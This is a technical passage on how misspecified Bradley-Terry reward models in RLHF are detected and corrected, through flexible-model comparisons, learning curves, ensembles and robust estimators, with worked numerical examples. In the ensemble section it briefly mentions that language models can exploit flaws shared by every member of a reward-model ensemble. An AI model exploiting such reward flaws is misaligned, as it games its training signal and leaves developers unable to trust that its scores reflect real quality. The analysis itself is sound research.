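The section on statistical tests described comparing the Bradley-Terry model with a more flexible one on new choices. The size of the flexible model's gain can also put a bound on misspecification. If $D$ is a model's misspecification and $E$ its estimation error plus optimisation shortfall, the gain in expected log loss is

$$\text{gain} = (D_{\text{BT}} + E_{\text{BT}}) - (D_{\text{general}} + E_{\text{general}}).$$

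Since $D_{\text{general}}$ cannot be negative, the gain is a lower bound on $D_{\text{BT}}$ if $E_{\text{BT}}$ is no larger than $E_{\text{general}}$. That condition is plausible when both models use the same data, network and amount of tuning, because the general model has more to learn. If the researchers tuned only the general model, $E_{\text{BT}}$ may be larger and the gain may overstate the misspecification.

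Chawla and colleagues' mixture model predicted held-out choices better than a Bradley-Terry model with a single ranking. Both models fit each item's scores freely, without a neural network that could confound the comparison. Part of the gain may still come from the mixture model's allowance for random answers, if the simpler model lacks one.

The evidence for reward models is mixed. On the combined HH-RLHF data, Siththaranjan and colleagues' ordinary model was 68.2% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68.4% for the normal-distribution version of their method and 66.2% for the evenly spaced version. The normal-distribution version is only slightly more general than the ordinary model and, like the comparison-difficulty model, cannot fit the three-response example. The evenly spaced version can fit it, but its extra flexibility did not improve accuracy.

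In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed a general preference model that gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest case, each response is a point $(u, v)$ on a plane, and the log-odds of choosing response 1 over response 2 are $u_1v_2 - v_1u_2$. If every $v$ is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Three points spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin form a cycle in which each response is preferred to the next with the same probability. The model scored higher than Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is known to be better. RewardBench measures accuracy rather than log loss on fresh human choices, so this gain cannot be converted into a bound on misspecification. No gain in accuracy would not rule out misspecification either, since the Bradley-Terry model already has the best possible accuracy in the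 three-response example.

### What a flat learning curve means

Another approach is to add data and see whether the error keeps falling. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Since both changes helped, neither noise nor a wrong preference formula was the only limit at that scale.

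*WorldPM* (2025) extended such curves to 15 million comparisons from public forums and networks of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance kept improving on tests of spotting deceptive answers, and the larger networks improved on questions with objective answers, but there was no trend on subjective preferences. The subjective tests used judgements from a small number of people or AI systems, possibly with different preferences from forum users. More forum data would then move the model towards the forum users' preferences rather than the judges'. In the simulated study with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, by contrast, the same source labelled everything and the gains continued, though very slowly.

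When a learning curve is flat and the training and test data come from the same people, the remaining error could be noise, misspecification or poor optimisation. Suppose two Bradley-Terry reward models both level off at a log loss of 0.575. The first learned from comparisons of three responses, in which people chose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 70%. The second learned from pairs with no responses in common, in which people chose one response 73.8% of the time, and it predicts that rate exactly. Only the first could improve with a different preference model, because a Bradley-Terry model cannot match all three of its rates.

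Repeated judgements distinguish the two cases. Two people agree 64.7% of the time in the first dataset and 61.3% in the second. Half the disagreement rate equals the second model's squared error but is 0.014 lower than the first model's. When there is a gap like this, a developer can check whether optimisation is the cause by training the same model longer or with other settings. If the error does not change, training a larger network with the same Bradley-Terry loss would show whether the network was the limit. Any gap that remains is probably due to the preference formula or to missing inputs such as the annotator's identity.

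### Why ensembles agree on the same mistake

Developers often train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning that the score is unreliable. This detects estimation error but can miss misspecification. Suppose the true probability of choosing A over B is 80%, and each model in an ensemble learns from its own sample of choices among A, B and C. With 100 comparisons per pair, the models' predictions for A over B have a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points around 68.1%. With 10,000 per pair, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points, so the predictions agree more closely but are still wrong.

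The members of a reward model ensemble usually share one dataset and differ only in their random seeds, so even estimation error is partly hidden. They all learn from the same sampling noise, and their disagreement reflects only how training handles cases the data don't settle. Resampling the comparisons for each member would give a better estimate of this error.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final training stage. However, language models could still exploit flaws that every member shared. Misspecification and biased annotators are two sources of such flaws.

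Unlike the spread of an ensemble, the spread of Siththaranjan and colleagues' score distributions represents variation in people's choices, so it need not shrink as data accumulate. If an ensemble agrees on a response but the predicted distribution is wide, more comparisons of the same kind would not help much.

### Estimators for a wrong preference model

Several training methods are presented as robust to a misspecified preference model, but they reduce different errors. The method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reduces estimation error, which arises because a reward model's fit depends partly on which pairs happened to be in the sample. The method first trains a more flexible preference model. For each comparison in the data, it subtracts the expected loss on that pair under the flexible model,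 then adds back the expected loss averaged over fresh pairs from the original language model. The two corrections cancel on average, so the method has the same best-fitting model as ordinary training, but its estimate of that model varies less from sample to sample.

Their theorem splits expected regret into a fixed term for the best-fitting model, a term proportional to the variance of the estimate, and a small remainder. The method lowers only the variance term. In the three-response example with randomly drawn pairs, a perfect flexible model would cut the estimation error by about 7% and leave the misspecification of 0.038 nats unchanged. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the large-sample benefit disappears. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, responses from the new method beat those from existing methods 77 to 81% of the time. This is a large improvement, but a win rate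 does not show whether estimation error or misspecification fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that when people differ and the features are normally distributed, a Bradley-Terry fit recovers a weighted average of people's preferences that gives the least weight to those who choose most consistently. Their estimator minimises the number of wrong predictions instead of the log loss, which changes which model fits best. If people's preferences are symmetric around the average, the new best fit recovers the ranking by average utility. In a simulation with AI personas based on real people, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%.

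This reduction comes with more estimation error, which the paper bounds at order $n^{-1/3}$. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as much data, rather than the four times needed in ordinary training of a fixed number of parameters. The method also depends on the symmetry assumption. Aouad and colleagues motivate it with a population much like the earlier one that chose between X and Y, where a majority has a slight preference and a minority has a strong one. In such cases the sign estimator can follow the majority and make the same mistake as the Bradley-Terry model.

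Xiao and colleagues keep the ordinary loss but replace the judgements of each pair with a single majority vote. A response that beats every other by majority then gets the highest score, which ordinary training does not guarantee. This works only with enough judgements per pair. When 55% of people prefer a response, a vote of three people picks it 57% of the time, and it takes about 270 people to reach 95%. With one label per pair, the majority vote is just one person's choice. Voting also discards the sizes of the majorities, so the reward model cannot learn how much better one response is than another.

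*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a loss that recovers average utility exactly if each type of annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model and one member of every type judges each pair. The loss uses only comparisons on which all the annotators agree. The odds that they all choose the first response rather than the second are the product of their individual odds, so the log-odds are the sum of their individual score gaps. For the two annotators who want an example or courtesy, the odds for A against B are 20 to 1. The logarithm of this is 3, and dividing by two gives the correct average of 1.5, whereas the log-odds of the pooled choices are only 0.98. The loss discards half of these comparisons because the two annotators disagree, and developers would have to know the types before collecting any data.

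If people share one set of scores but the link is not logistic, the methods for mixed populations are unnecessary. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) learns the policy without assuming a shape for the link. This removes link misspecification but requires estimating more from the same data. The method still assumes that every choice depends on a difference of scores through one common curve. The choices of 80%, 80% and 70% violate that assumption.
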